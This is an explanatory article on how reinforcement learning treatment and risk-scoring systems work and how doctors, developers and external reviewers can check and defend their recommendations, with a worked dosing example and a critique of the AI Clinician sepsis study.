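# Human oversight and external review of reinforcement learning systems in healthcare and criminal justice

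## How reinforcement learning systems decide and why their decisions are hard to check

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to choose actions that maximise its total score over time. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots and, in healthcare, decisions that doctors make repeatedly for the same patient, such as how much fluid to give someone with sepsis, how to set a ventilator or how much insulin to inject. They have also proposed it for courts and police forces, but in the documented cases judges and probation officers have used older and simpler kinds of algorithm.

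In each of these settings, the decision affects a person who may later ask for reasons. The usual safeguard is a professional who sees the system's recommendation and can reject it. The protection this gives depends on what the professional can check, and part of what makes an RL recommendation right or wrong cannot be seen when the recommendation appears. Someone independent of the developer and of the hospital or court may therefore have to examine the whole system. The subject here is policies that recommend actions about people, not the many language models that are also trained with RL.

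### States, actions, rewards and values

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of RL in healthcare, translates the field's vocabulary into clinical terms. A state describes the patient at one moment, with details such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An action is something the clinician can do, such as giving a certain dose of a drug. The reward is a number used during training to rate how good an outcome was. Designers often combine small rewards for an improving severity score with a large one for survival at the end. The policy is the rule the system has learned for choosing an action in every state.

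Most of this work assumes a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Perera and colleagues concede that this assumption fits medicine imperfectly, because measurements arrive at irregular intervals and a record shows only part of a patient's condition.

An RL system looks for the action with the best long-run total, which may differ from the action with the best immediate result. For this it needs action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of an action *a* in a state *s* is the total reward to expect if one takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

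Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, P is the probability of reaching it, r is the reward received on the way there, and "max" means taking the best action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, except at 1, where a reward counts the same whenever it comes. An action's value is the average, over the possible next states, of the reward received plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from there.

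The equation defines values in terms of other values, so a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts with a guess, calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats until the values barely change. Q-learning does something similar using individual observed steps, without knowing the probabilities in advance. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that most earlier clinical work used methods based on Q-learning.

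### Two doses for an unstable patient

Take an invented drug and an unstable patient. At each decision the doctor gives a low or a high dose, with these chances:

| Dose | Death | No change | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

A patient who becomes stable goes on to survive with probability 0.95. One who does not change faces the same choice again. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and γ is 1, so a Q-value is simply a probability of survival. Write V for the value of being unstable, which is the larger of the two Q-values. The Bellman equation then gives:

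Q(low) = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.50 × V = 0.285 + 0.50 V

Q(high) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.15 × V = 0.570 + 0.15 V

If V starts at zero, the values are 0.285 for the low dose and 0.570 for the high dose. Substituting the higher value for V each time gives 0.570 and 0.656, then 0.613 and 0.668, and the values eventually settle at about 0.62 and 0.67. The policy therefore recommends the high dose.

The doctor sees a recommendation for the high dose, which raises the patient's immediate risk of death from 20 to 25 percent. But the high dose leaves only 15 percent of patients still unstable and in need of another dangerous round of treatment, compared with half on the low dose. Giving low doses throughout would save 57 percent of such patients, while giving the low dose once and the high dose from then on would save 62 percent.

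The recommendation can be wrong if the probabilities behind it are wrong. If the high dose actually killed 35 percent of patients and stabilised 50 percent, the low dose would be the better choice, by 0.57 to 0.56, even though the individual patient would look the same.

### Recommendations, risk scores and learning from records

In the documented cases, courts and probation services have used risk scores, not RL. A risk score is a fixed statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Perera and colleagues write that conventional prediction addresses "what will happen", while RL addresses "what should be done". A high score does not show whether the judge should detain the defendant, release him or order treatment, or whether any of these would lower the risk. An RL policy selects the action itself, and it is trained on a reward in which someone has already weighed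 the possible outcomes against one another.

Risk scores and treatment recommendations also differ in how an auditor can test them. An auditor can check how many people with high risk scores were arrested again, although this test is less reliable for people who were detained, because they had little opportunity to reoffend. A treatment recommendation can't be tested this way, because if the doctor gave the low dose, nobody can observe what the high dose would have done to the same patient. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under a different one. Contextual bandits are a simple form of RL that choose one action per case and learn from the immediate result, without the long chain of later decisions.

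In its original form, RL learns by trial and error. A hospital can assign doses at random in a clinical trial, with consent and under a protocol, but it cannot let a partly trained policy experiment freely on patients. Two papers slightly overstate this limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives hospital dosing as an example of a setting where trial and error is impossible or too costly, and *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes trial and error on real patients as strictly prohibited. Because hospitals cannot allow free experimentation, clinical researchers rely mostly on offline RL, which trains only on records of past decisions. Each record holds a state, the action the clinician took, the reward and the state that followed.

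Learning from old records protects patients during training, but the new policy may later lead patients into states that those records hardly cover, where its value estimates are little better than guesses. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the reason offline RL is still difficult. It also describes a common compromise in which developers train a policy offline, deploy it and then fine-tune it with newly collected data.

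A policy that keeps learning after release may drift away from the version that was examined beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes such a system, which requests an expert's label when its Q-value estimators disagree on a case and passes its recommendations through a safety gate. One of the learners compared in the experiments updated itself 80 times, and a reviewer who had approved the initial version would have to decide whether that approval still covered the version after the last update. The experiments used synthetic patients, with ten numbers describing each state and five treatments to choose from, so they show that the mechanism runs but not whether it would be safe on a ward.

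### Sources of opacity

People call RL systems opaque for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Jenna Burrell made this point about algorithms in general in 2016, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts. She distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among people who do not write code, and the opacity that machine learning itself produces at scale. Training or a hired expert can close the gap in technical knowledge. *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies the same division to medicine and calls the third kind "cognitive mismatch", because the system optimises over a very large number of variables at once in a way that does not correspond to steps of human reasoning. RL adds two difficulties that Burrell's list does not single out: the system chooses actions for their expected later effects, and somebody else chose the reward it is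 trained to maximise.

Trade secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because it is a choice. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the developers and users of decision systems as agents of the public, who may invoke secrecy to hide bias or poor quality as well as to protect an investment. The legitimate argument for secrecy is that it stops rivals from copying an innovation before its maker has recovered the cost. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak where a public body commissions a custom system, since the contract already pays for the development, and baseless where a government builds its own. The argument is stronger for products sold off the shelf, but even there, they hold, a regulator can ordinarily require disclosure of the characteristics of the training data and the main design parameters, and can vary what else must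 be disclosed by audience and by stage. They add that decision systems resemble what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge accurately even after use. For example, a hospital might use a dosing policy for a year and still not know whether it had helped.

Publishing the code does not make a neural network intelligible. The two-dose example has only two Q-values, but a real state may combine dozens of measurements. No table can hold an entry for every combination, so deep RL replaces the table with a neural network that uses many weights to compute approximate values. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes intuitive sense. The two-dose model meets both criteria. Simulatability depends more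 on a model's size than on its type, so a very deep decision tree may not be simulatable, while a network with a few hidden nodes may be.

Glanois and colleagues also insist that the inputs, the model of transitions and rewards, and the decision rule must each be intelligible, and a system can be intelligible in one of these but not another. They use "interpretability" for a quality of the model itself and "explainability" for an outside procedure, usually applied after training, that gives an account of the model's decisions. The distinction matters when a vendor offers explanations, because an account produced afterwards may fit the recommendation without matching the computation that led to it.

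Every number in the two-dose example is public, and the arithmetic takes a few minutes. A reviewer who considered only the patient's present danger would still object to the high dose, because its justification depends on states the patient has not yet reached. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, trace this difficulty to the value function, which combines rewards from many possible futures into one number without showing when and where they are expected. Nobody could work out the 25 percent risk in the first round from the figure 0.67 alone.

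Their remedy is to break the number up again into expected outcomes, one for each future step, both for the recommended action and for an alternative. For the two doses, if a stable patient's fate takes one further step to settle, such a breakdown gives these cumulative risks of death:

| Choice now (high dose afterwards) | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
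| High dose | 25.0% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Low dose | 20.0% | 34.0% | 37.4% | 38.0% |

The high dose is worse for one step and better from the second step on. A doctor can use a table like this to question the system's recommendation. She may know that a surgeon will be free in an hour and that this patient only has to survive until then, so only the first column matters. But the table is based on the same records as the policy. If those records misrepresent what the high dose does, the table will be wrong too, however precise its figures look.

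The reward contains a hidden value judgement. In the example, survival counts as 1 however it comes about. Suppose the high dose often damages the kidneys, so the designers give only 0.8 for the survival of a patient who has ever received it. The low dose now scores higher, 0.57 to 0.54, although no medical probability has changed. Designers write most reward functions by hand, and Perera and colleagues warn that such functions are vulnerable to misspecification. They describe an alternative, inverse RL, which infers the reward from what experts did. The value judgement then comes from the habits of the recorded doctors rather than from the designer, and it may be even harder to find.

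Neither the doctor nor the patient decided how much weight the system's reward gives to survival relative to kidney function. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to make this trade-off visible. Before training, the designers split the reward into named parts, such as survival and kidney function, that add up to the whole. The Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action, then split in the same way, so a reviewer can see which part decided the system's choice. Even a finer breakdown will not settle whether a patient would accept the trade-off.

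### Who checks, and what each can see

Case-by-case review means that a person checks each recommendation before it takes effect. Developer validation means that the developer tests its own system, typically before release. External review means that a body independent of both the developer and the user examines the system.

Unlike other reviewers, a doctor reviewing a single case can observe the patient directly. She may have noticed a change that no sensor recorded, or know that the last laboratory result came from a bad sample. When she overrides the policy for such a reason, she adds information that the policy's state description lacked.

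She would have difficulty noticing that the policy's estimates are wrong. If the high dose kills 35 percent of patients and the system's estimate is 25 percent, she can't detect the error from one patient's death, because she would expect deaths fairly often at either rate. By a standard calculation (a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power), it would take about 160 patients on the high dose to tell the two rates apart. Those patients would have to be comparable, and somebody would have to count the deaths.

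The developer may well have enough records for such a count, but it also chose the reward and the training data, and it profits from a favourable answer. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same conflict of interest in the context of secrecy and gaming, where they advise against taking decision-makers' claims at face value. An external reviewer can question the reward, repeat the analysis and compare error rates between groups of people. Cofone and Strandburg propose that strong disparities in these rates should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. However, an external reviewer cannot be at the bedside at all hours, and a finding about one version of a system does not automatically hold for the next.

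Case-by-case review is also vulnerable to reviewers' automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. The formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces, covers two errors. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they wrongly follow its advice.

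*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The product did not exist and the researchers planted the errors, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed machine advice and are weak evidence of error rates with any real tool. These radiologists had the evidence for the right answer in front of them, but a doctor has less evidence when judging a dose that is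 justified by what happens several decisions later.

The doctor also faces a dilemma that the radiologists did not. In the two-dose example, the high dose is right even though the evidence she can see favors the low dose. If she trusts that evidence and gives the low dose, her patients' survival rate will be five percentage points lower. But if she learns to accept recommendations that look wrong, she will also accept the ones that are wrong. Telling her to be more vigilant does not help, because correct and incorrect recommendations can look equally wrong from the bedside.

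*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, leaving clinicians less able to catch the remaining failures. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that high workload, complex tasks and time pressure also make the bias more likely, and concludes that hospitals can reduce it but cannot reliably eliminate it. Researchers have tried training people about the bias, exposing them to system failures and prompting them to verify the system's advice, mostly with little success. In experiments cited by the prescribing study, some participants followed incorrect advice even after looking up enough information to show that it was wrong.

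## What makes an automated decision defensible

A decision is defensible if its maker can justify it, with reasons and evidence, to the person affected and to a court or regulator. A doctor's approval of a system's recommended dose does not by itself justify the dose if she cannot reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. Patients sometimes die despite careful treatment or recover despite careless treatment, so courts and inspectors look mainly at what the decision-maker knew and did at the time. The kind of justification they expect depends on whether the decision-maker is a public official, a doctor or a probation officer.

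### Public law, medicine and probation

Public law puts most weight on the reasons for a decision. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that appeal courts look for errors in a judge's reasons, and that giving none can be a ground of appeal. Officials outside the courts have no general duty to explain every decision, but statutes often require them to, and so does the common law where a decision resembles a court's. The person affected must normally also have a chance to present her side. An official with discretion may not hand it to someone else without authority, or apply a fixed rule to every case. Chesterman argues that both of these older rules can cover AI systems. A parole board that always followed a risk score would have difficulty defending its decisions under them, however accurate the score was.

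To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts start from what other doctors would do. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper, even if others disagree, and the jury found for the hospital. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the expert opinion supporting the practice must withstand logical scrutiny. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors must also take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives, even if other doctors would not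 have disclosed them.

Under *Bolam*, a doctor who followed a dosing policy could call colleagues who do the same to testify, but *Bolitho* would require those colleagues to explain why following it is sensible. Saying that the software is usually right would help only if someone had measured how often it is right.

The criminologist Hazel Kemshall developed a similar standard for British probation in the late 1990s. Under her standard, a decision about a potentially dangerous offender is defensible if the officer took all reasonable steps, used reliable assessment methods, collected information and evaluated it thoroughly, followed policy, and recorded the decision and carried it out. She contrasts this with a defensive decision, which is meant to protect the officer or the agency from blame. Both kinds can leave the same records, because an officer may fill in a risk score either to help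 plan supervision or to avoid criticism. Chesterman cites a survey of Canadian lawyers and judges who did not consider risk tools especially reliable but favoured them partly because using them reduced the chance of being blamed for what happened next.

### Models that people can read

The most direct way to be able to give reasons for a decision is to use a model people can understand. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that developers should build such models from the outset instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can misstate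 the reasons for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a separate explanatory model could produce the explanation that someone is likely to be arrested "because they are black" when the original model never used race.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. It draws on more than 130 factors and does not use RL. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a machine learning algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list and COMPAS had similar error rates on the Broward data.

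The shorter model is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. A judge can see at once that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current offence, and can allow for it. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this.

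Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. In her work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms run on the same dataset differed in performance by at most 1 percent, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. The wider evidence is mixed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several empirical comparisons that found no clear trade-off. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, are sympathetic to Rudin but report that restricting a model's size or form often reduces accuracy. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. Her claim is strongest for recidivism scores, where she has a direct comparison.

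It is harder to apply to a policy that works over time. The policy in the two-dose example fits on one line: give the high dose for as long as the patient is unstable. Any doctor can read, remember and follow it without a computer, but reading it will not tell her whether the death rates behind it are correct. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. An interpretable policy provides an explanation, but a justification depends on facts about patients that no form of model can guarantee.

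Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stricter would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. Both are fairly easy to apply to risk scores, but comparing dosing policies requires a trial or an off-policy estimate. The weaker proposal would still be useful because the maker of a deep RL system would have to show that the system outperforms a rule short enough to print on a card.

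### Tested benefit without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium treats mood disorders. Plausible explanations have also supported bad treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing of results deserves more trust than a plausible explanation of them. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of some offsetting benefit, "a lethal prejudice", because some patients will go undiagnosed if a hospital uses the less accurate of two diagnostic systems on the grounds that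 it is easier to understand.

Durán and Jongsma, whose work Buijsman discusses, take a similar view of an imagined chemotherapy system called "dose-AI". They argue that a doctor is justified in trusting its dose if the system is reliable, even if she cannot follow its calculation. Besides scoring well on tests, a reliable system must have been specified, coded and maintained by competent people, and its inputs must make sense to experts in the field. A program that rated criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard, however well it scored.

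People who use an accurate system do not necessarily make accurate decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and could then revise their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. They scored 53.9 percent, against 55.5 percent for a control group without the system. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with a highly accurate assistant did worse than those with a less accurate one because they made less effort. Neither study involved doctors, but Hatherley and colleagues found little evidence that even very accurate diagnostic systems had improved patients' health.

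This weakens a defence that cites only a test score, but it weakens London's underlying idea much less, because the trials that vindicated aspirin measured what happened to patients. His critics also can't assume that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds, such as lists of the most influential inputs, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. A few studies found more improvement with explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check.

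Other critics attack the comparison with drugs. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) compares AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because users need to know how the machine can fail. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that an opaque model trained on one population may fail in another without anyone noticing until patients are harmed. Ordinary dosing formulas have failed in a similar way. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) reports that most of the studies behind the algorithms for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, used patient groups that were more than 95 percent white European by ancestry. Robust evidence now shows that these algorithms give black patients too low a dose, which puts them at risk of stroke and heart attack.

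Validation also covers only the use that was tested. The same work describes the Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire published in 2005 and intended to identify patients who needed closer observation during treatment. Doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw painkillers, a different decision with different harms.

London's standard is harder to meet for a sequential policy than for a diagnostic system. A diagnostic system can be tested on scans that experts have already labeled correctly, but no such labels exist for the right dose at each point in a patient's treatment. The nearest equivalent is a trial that compares survival between patients whose care is guided by the policy and patients who receive usual care. If usual care in the two-dose example meant low doses throughout, the trial would compare survival rates of 57 and 67 percent and, by the same standard calculation as before, would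 need about 360 patients in each group. It would measure how well patients do when doctors use the policy and sometimes overrule it, which is what a hospital needs to know.

An average can also hide harm to some people. Suppose the policy raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points for 90% of patients and lowered it by twenty points for the other 10%. The average gain in the trial would be seven points. The doctor could truthfully tell the family of a patient in the smaller group that patients did better on average under the policy, even though she had given him the wrong treatment.

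### Whether people meet the same standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt an assumption that both camps tend to make, that a human decision-maker could have given proper reasons. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent justifications afterwards, so critics may be holding machines to a standard that no judge or doctor meets. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports a related suggestion by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people ask less of human decision-makers because they mistakenly believe they understand them.

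In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with a simple equation at predicting the grades of 162 freshmen. The equation used only school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors also had interviews, personality tests and their own impressions, but did slightly worse. *Supervising Automated Decisions* explains that school rank and aptitude score accounted for 31 percent of the variation in students' grades but 49 percent of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had relied too heavily on these two measures and made no systematic use of the other information.

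Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that demanding more transparency from opaque AI is mistaken because it is already at least as transparent as people are. Even if opaque AI is that transparent, the conclusion is doubtful, since the obscurity of doctors' reasoning may be a reason to make both doctors and AI more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

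In practice, a dosing policy can repeat the same error in every hospital that buys it, while one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, and colleagues who do things differently may notice it. People also work under checks that developed because their reasoning is opaque. Juries give no reasons, but as Chesterman notes, a judge guides them and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. An equal standard for a learned policy would therefore include some equivalent of the training, supervision and appeals that apply to human judgement.

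Zerilli and colleagues have a strong argument against rejecting a policy merely because its user cannot derive each dose. A doctor who chose the high dose from experience could not supply the long-run death rates either. But she could say whether she had considered this patient's kidneys and what would have changed her mind. The policy's user can answer the same questions about the policy only if someone has investigated how its doses change with facts such as kidney function.

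### Reasons owed to the person affected

Some philosophers hold that people affected by an opaque system's decisions have a claim to reasons even if the system produces better results in practice. In the literature Buijsman reviews, Vredenburgh bases this claim on informed self-advocacy, because people need to know how a decision works to present their case, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes. Lazar bases it on legitimacy, because those who hold power over others must be accountable for how they use it. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) applies a similar argument to doctors and concludes that they should avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems. He treats London's point about aspirin and lithium as the best objection to his view.

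Greater accuracy would help with only the first of Chesterman's three concerns about opacity, which is that it may produce inferior decisions. Opacity may also hide impermissible decisions, such as a longer sentence imposed because of race, which would be wrong even if the statistics supported it. The third concern is that some decisions are illegitimate without public reasoning, however good the result, and his clearest example is court judgments. He accepts that medicine is different, since regulators approve treatments on trial results and patients can weigh the risks themselves. Patients may see it that way too. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury study in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere.

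One could answer the procedural argument by publishing facts about the system as a whole, such as its objective, error rates and effects on different groups. Buijsman thinks this is useful but insufficient, because a system that is acceptable overall can still be wrong about one person, and that person needs to know what to dispute. *Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that officials can use statistics about other people and still treat someone as an individual, provided they take account of all the relevant facts about that person. But a judge who learns that a defendant has found a job cannot tell how far an opaque score already reflects his job prospects, so she may count the job twice or not at all. The chapter concludes that using opaque statistical software to decide how to treat people is unjustified, however closely humans supervise it.

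Buijsman is less strict. He objects to arrangements in which the system in effect makes the decision and a person checks it. He prefers to give opaque systems a separate task. One sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, so the doctor can explain the final diagnosis entirely by the test results. A health insurer lets software approve claims, but an employee assesses every claim the software does not approve, without the software's help, so anyone whose claim is refused can get reasons from the employee who refused it.

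RL policies that recommend doses are what Buijsman wants to avoid, because the recommendation and the decision have the same content. If they were moved to a separate role, the doctor in the two-dose example would reason independently and start with the low dose, and fewer of her patients would survive. A second doctor, called in whenever the system disagreed with her, would see the same evidence and probably make the same choice. The insurer's solution would not work here either, because neither dose is a harmless option that software could approve alone. Buijsman accepts that the outcome-based objection to an opaque system disappears if the system still leads to better results despite all the difficulties of using it, but the procedural objection would remain.

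In medicine, a doctor may be able to give a real reason for an automated decision. If a trial has shown that the high dose saves lives overall, the doctor can tell the patient or his family that it raises the risk of death in the next round from 20 to 25 percent but lowers the total risk from 38 to 33 percent. Someone who cares more about the next hour than about the final odds can object to that reason. The doctor can give it because the policy is simple enough to test and state. With a deep RL policy that distinguishes thousands of states, she would have a trial result for the policy as a whole but no comparable figures for the individual patient.

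Better long-term results would be a weaker justification in court than in medicine, where the patient who takes the extra risk now is also the one who may benefit later. A policy that imposed strict supervision on one offender because it reduced total crime over several years would burden him for the benefit of others. He could fairly ask what he had done to deserve it, and the reduction in total crime would not be an answer. The documented court and probation systems do not go this far, since they only score risk, but the same question already arises when a judge lengthens a sentence because of a score.

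### What a defender must be able to show

No single position settles every case. Tested benefit can carry much of the defence in a hospital, while a court needs reasons that stand up without it. The decision-maker's own notes can establish some of the following points, but those about the system's goal and its results across many people require evidence from someone who has examined the system. To defend a decision that relied on an automated recommendation or score, one should be able to show that:

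1. The decision-maker had authority to use the system for this kind of decision, and somebody had tested it for that use.
2. The reward or score measures an outcome that is right to pursue, and it is clear who chose it and what it leaves out.
3. People fared better with the system, as its users actually applied it, than under the practice it replaced. The evidence covers people like the one affected and the version in use.
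4. The data about this person were correct, and the decision-maker considered relevant facts that the system lacked.
5. She had the time, information and authority to reject the recommendation.
6. The reasons she gave match how she reached the decision and are specific enough to dispute.
7. The records allow someone else to find an error, and that person has the power to correct it.

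## The AI Clinician: sepsis doses learned from hospital records

Before any trial, developers usually use old records to estimate how well patients would do under a learned policy. The best-known policy evaluated this way is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis. Researchers have argued about the evidence for it since it appeared in 2018.

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. How much of each they give, and when, varies widely, and too much fluid can do harm. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an RL policy to choose the doses of fluids and vasopressors.

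### From hospital records to a table of doses

The developers selected 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission they took 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received, over a period of up to 72 hours around the estimated onset of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour blocks, then averaged the heart rate readings and added up the urine measurements within each block.

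A clustering algorithm grouped blocks with similar measurements into 750 clusters, and each cluster became one state. Two more states represented death and discharge. Having many states preserves differences between patients, but with more than 1,000, each would have contained too few records.

An action was the total volume of fluid and the highest rate of vasopressor over a whole block. Each treatment had five levels, one for no dose and four that divided the doses doctors had given into quarters, which made 25 combinations.

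The developers used 80 percent of the admissions to count how often each state followed each pairing of state and dose, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the system from recommending doses that doctors had rarely tried. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one. The developers found the best policy by policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, calculates the value of each dose in each state under that policy, switches every state to the dose with the highest value, and repeats until no dose changes.

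The result is a table with one dose combination for each of 750 states, and it uses no neural network. A reviewer can print the table, but each row represents a cluster of measurements rather than a condition a doctor could name. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had presented a deep RL version a year earlier, and many later sepsis studies also used neural networks.

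*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) lists several limitations of the AI Clinician's design. The system covers only two treatments, and clustering discards detail about each patient. Its only goal is survival, while doctors also care about keeping a patient stable over the next few hours and about lasting kidney damage. Survival at 90 days depends partly on what happens after the patient leaves intensive care.

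### The survival claim

The developers repeated the procedure 500 times, with different samples of the records and different clusterings. They kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on the 20 percent of admissions left out of training. Because the best of 500 scores is partly due to luck, they tested the chosen policy on a second database, with 79,073 admissions from 128 American hospitals. This database did not record who was alive after 90 days, so they counted deaths in hospital instead.

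On average the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. Komorowski and colleagues put the value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9 and that of the policy at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to 100.

Death and survival are 200 points apart on this scale, so a gain of 27.6 points corresponds to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the slight discount. Only about 16 in 100 of these patients died in hospital, so the estimate, taken literally, means that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have prevented about five of every six deaths. The developers did not put it that way, and they noted that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years. A gain this large is a reason to suspect the method used to estimate it.

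They had a second piece of evidence. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give roughly the recommended doses, and it rose as the actual dose moved away from the recommendation in either direction. This pattern can appear even if the dose makes no difference at all. Take 1,000 invented patients, 200 of whom have a complication that doctors can see but that the records do not show. Doctors give the system's dose to most ordinary patients and try something else for most of the others:

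| Patients | Given the system's dose | Deaths | Given another dose | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (10% die) | 600 | 60 | 200 | 20 |
| With the hidden complication (40% die) | 50 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| All | 650 | 80 (12%) | 350 | 80 (23%) |

Patients who received the system's dose died about half as often, although no dose changed anyone's chance of survival. This is confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The developers did not adjust for it when they compared doses, and they wrote that the system would need prospective testing in clinical trials.

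### Weighing old records for a new policy

The figure of 84.5 is an off-policy estimate, calculated from records of the doctors' decisions. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which those decisions resemble the new policy's.

Write π(a | s) for the probability that the new policy chooses dose *a* in state *s*, and b(a | s) for the probability that the doctors chose it. The weight of patient *i* is the product of the ratios at every step *t* of the record:

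wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

If Gᵢ is the total reward in that patient's record, the estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average:

V = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

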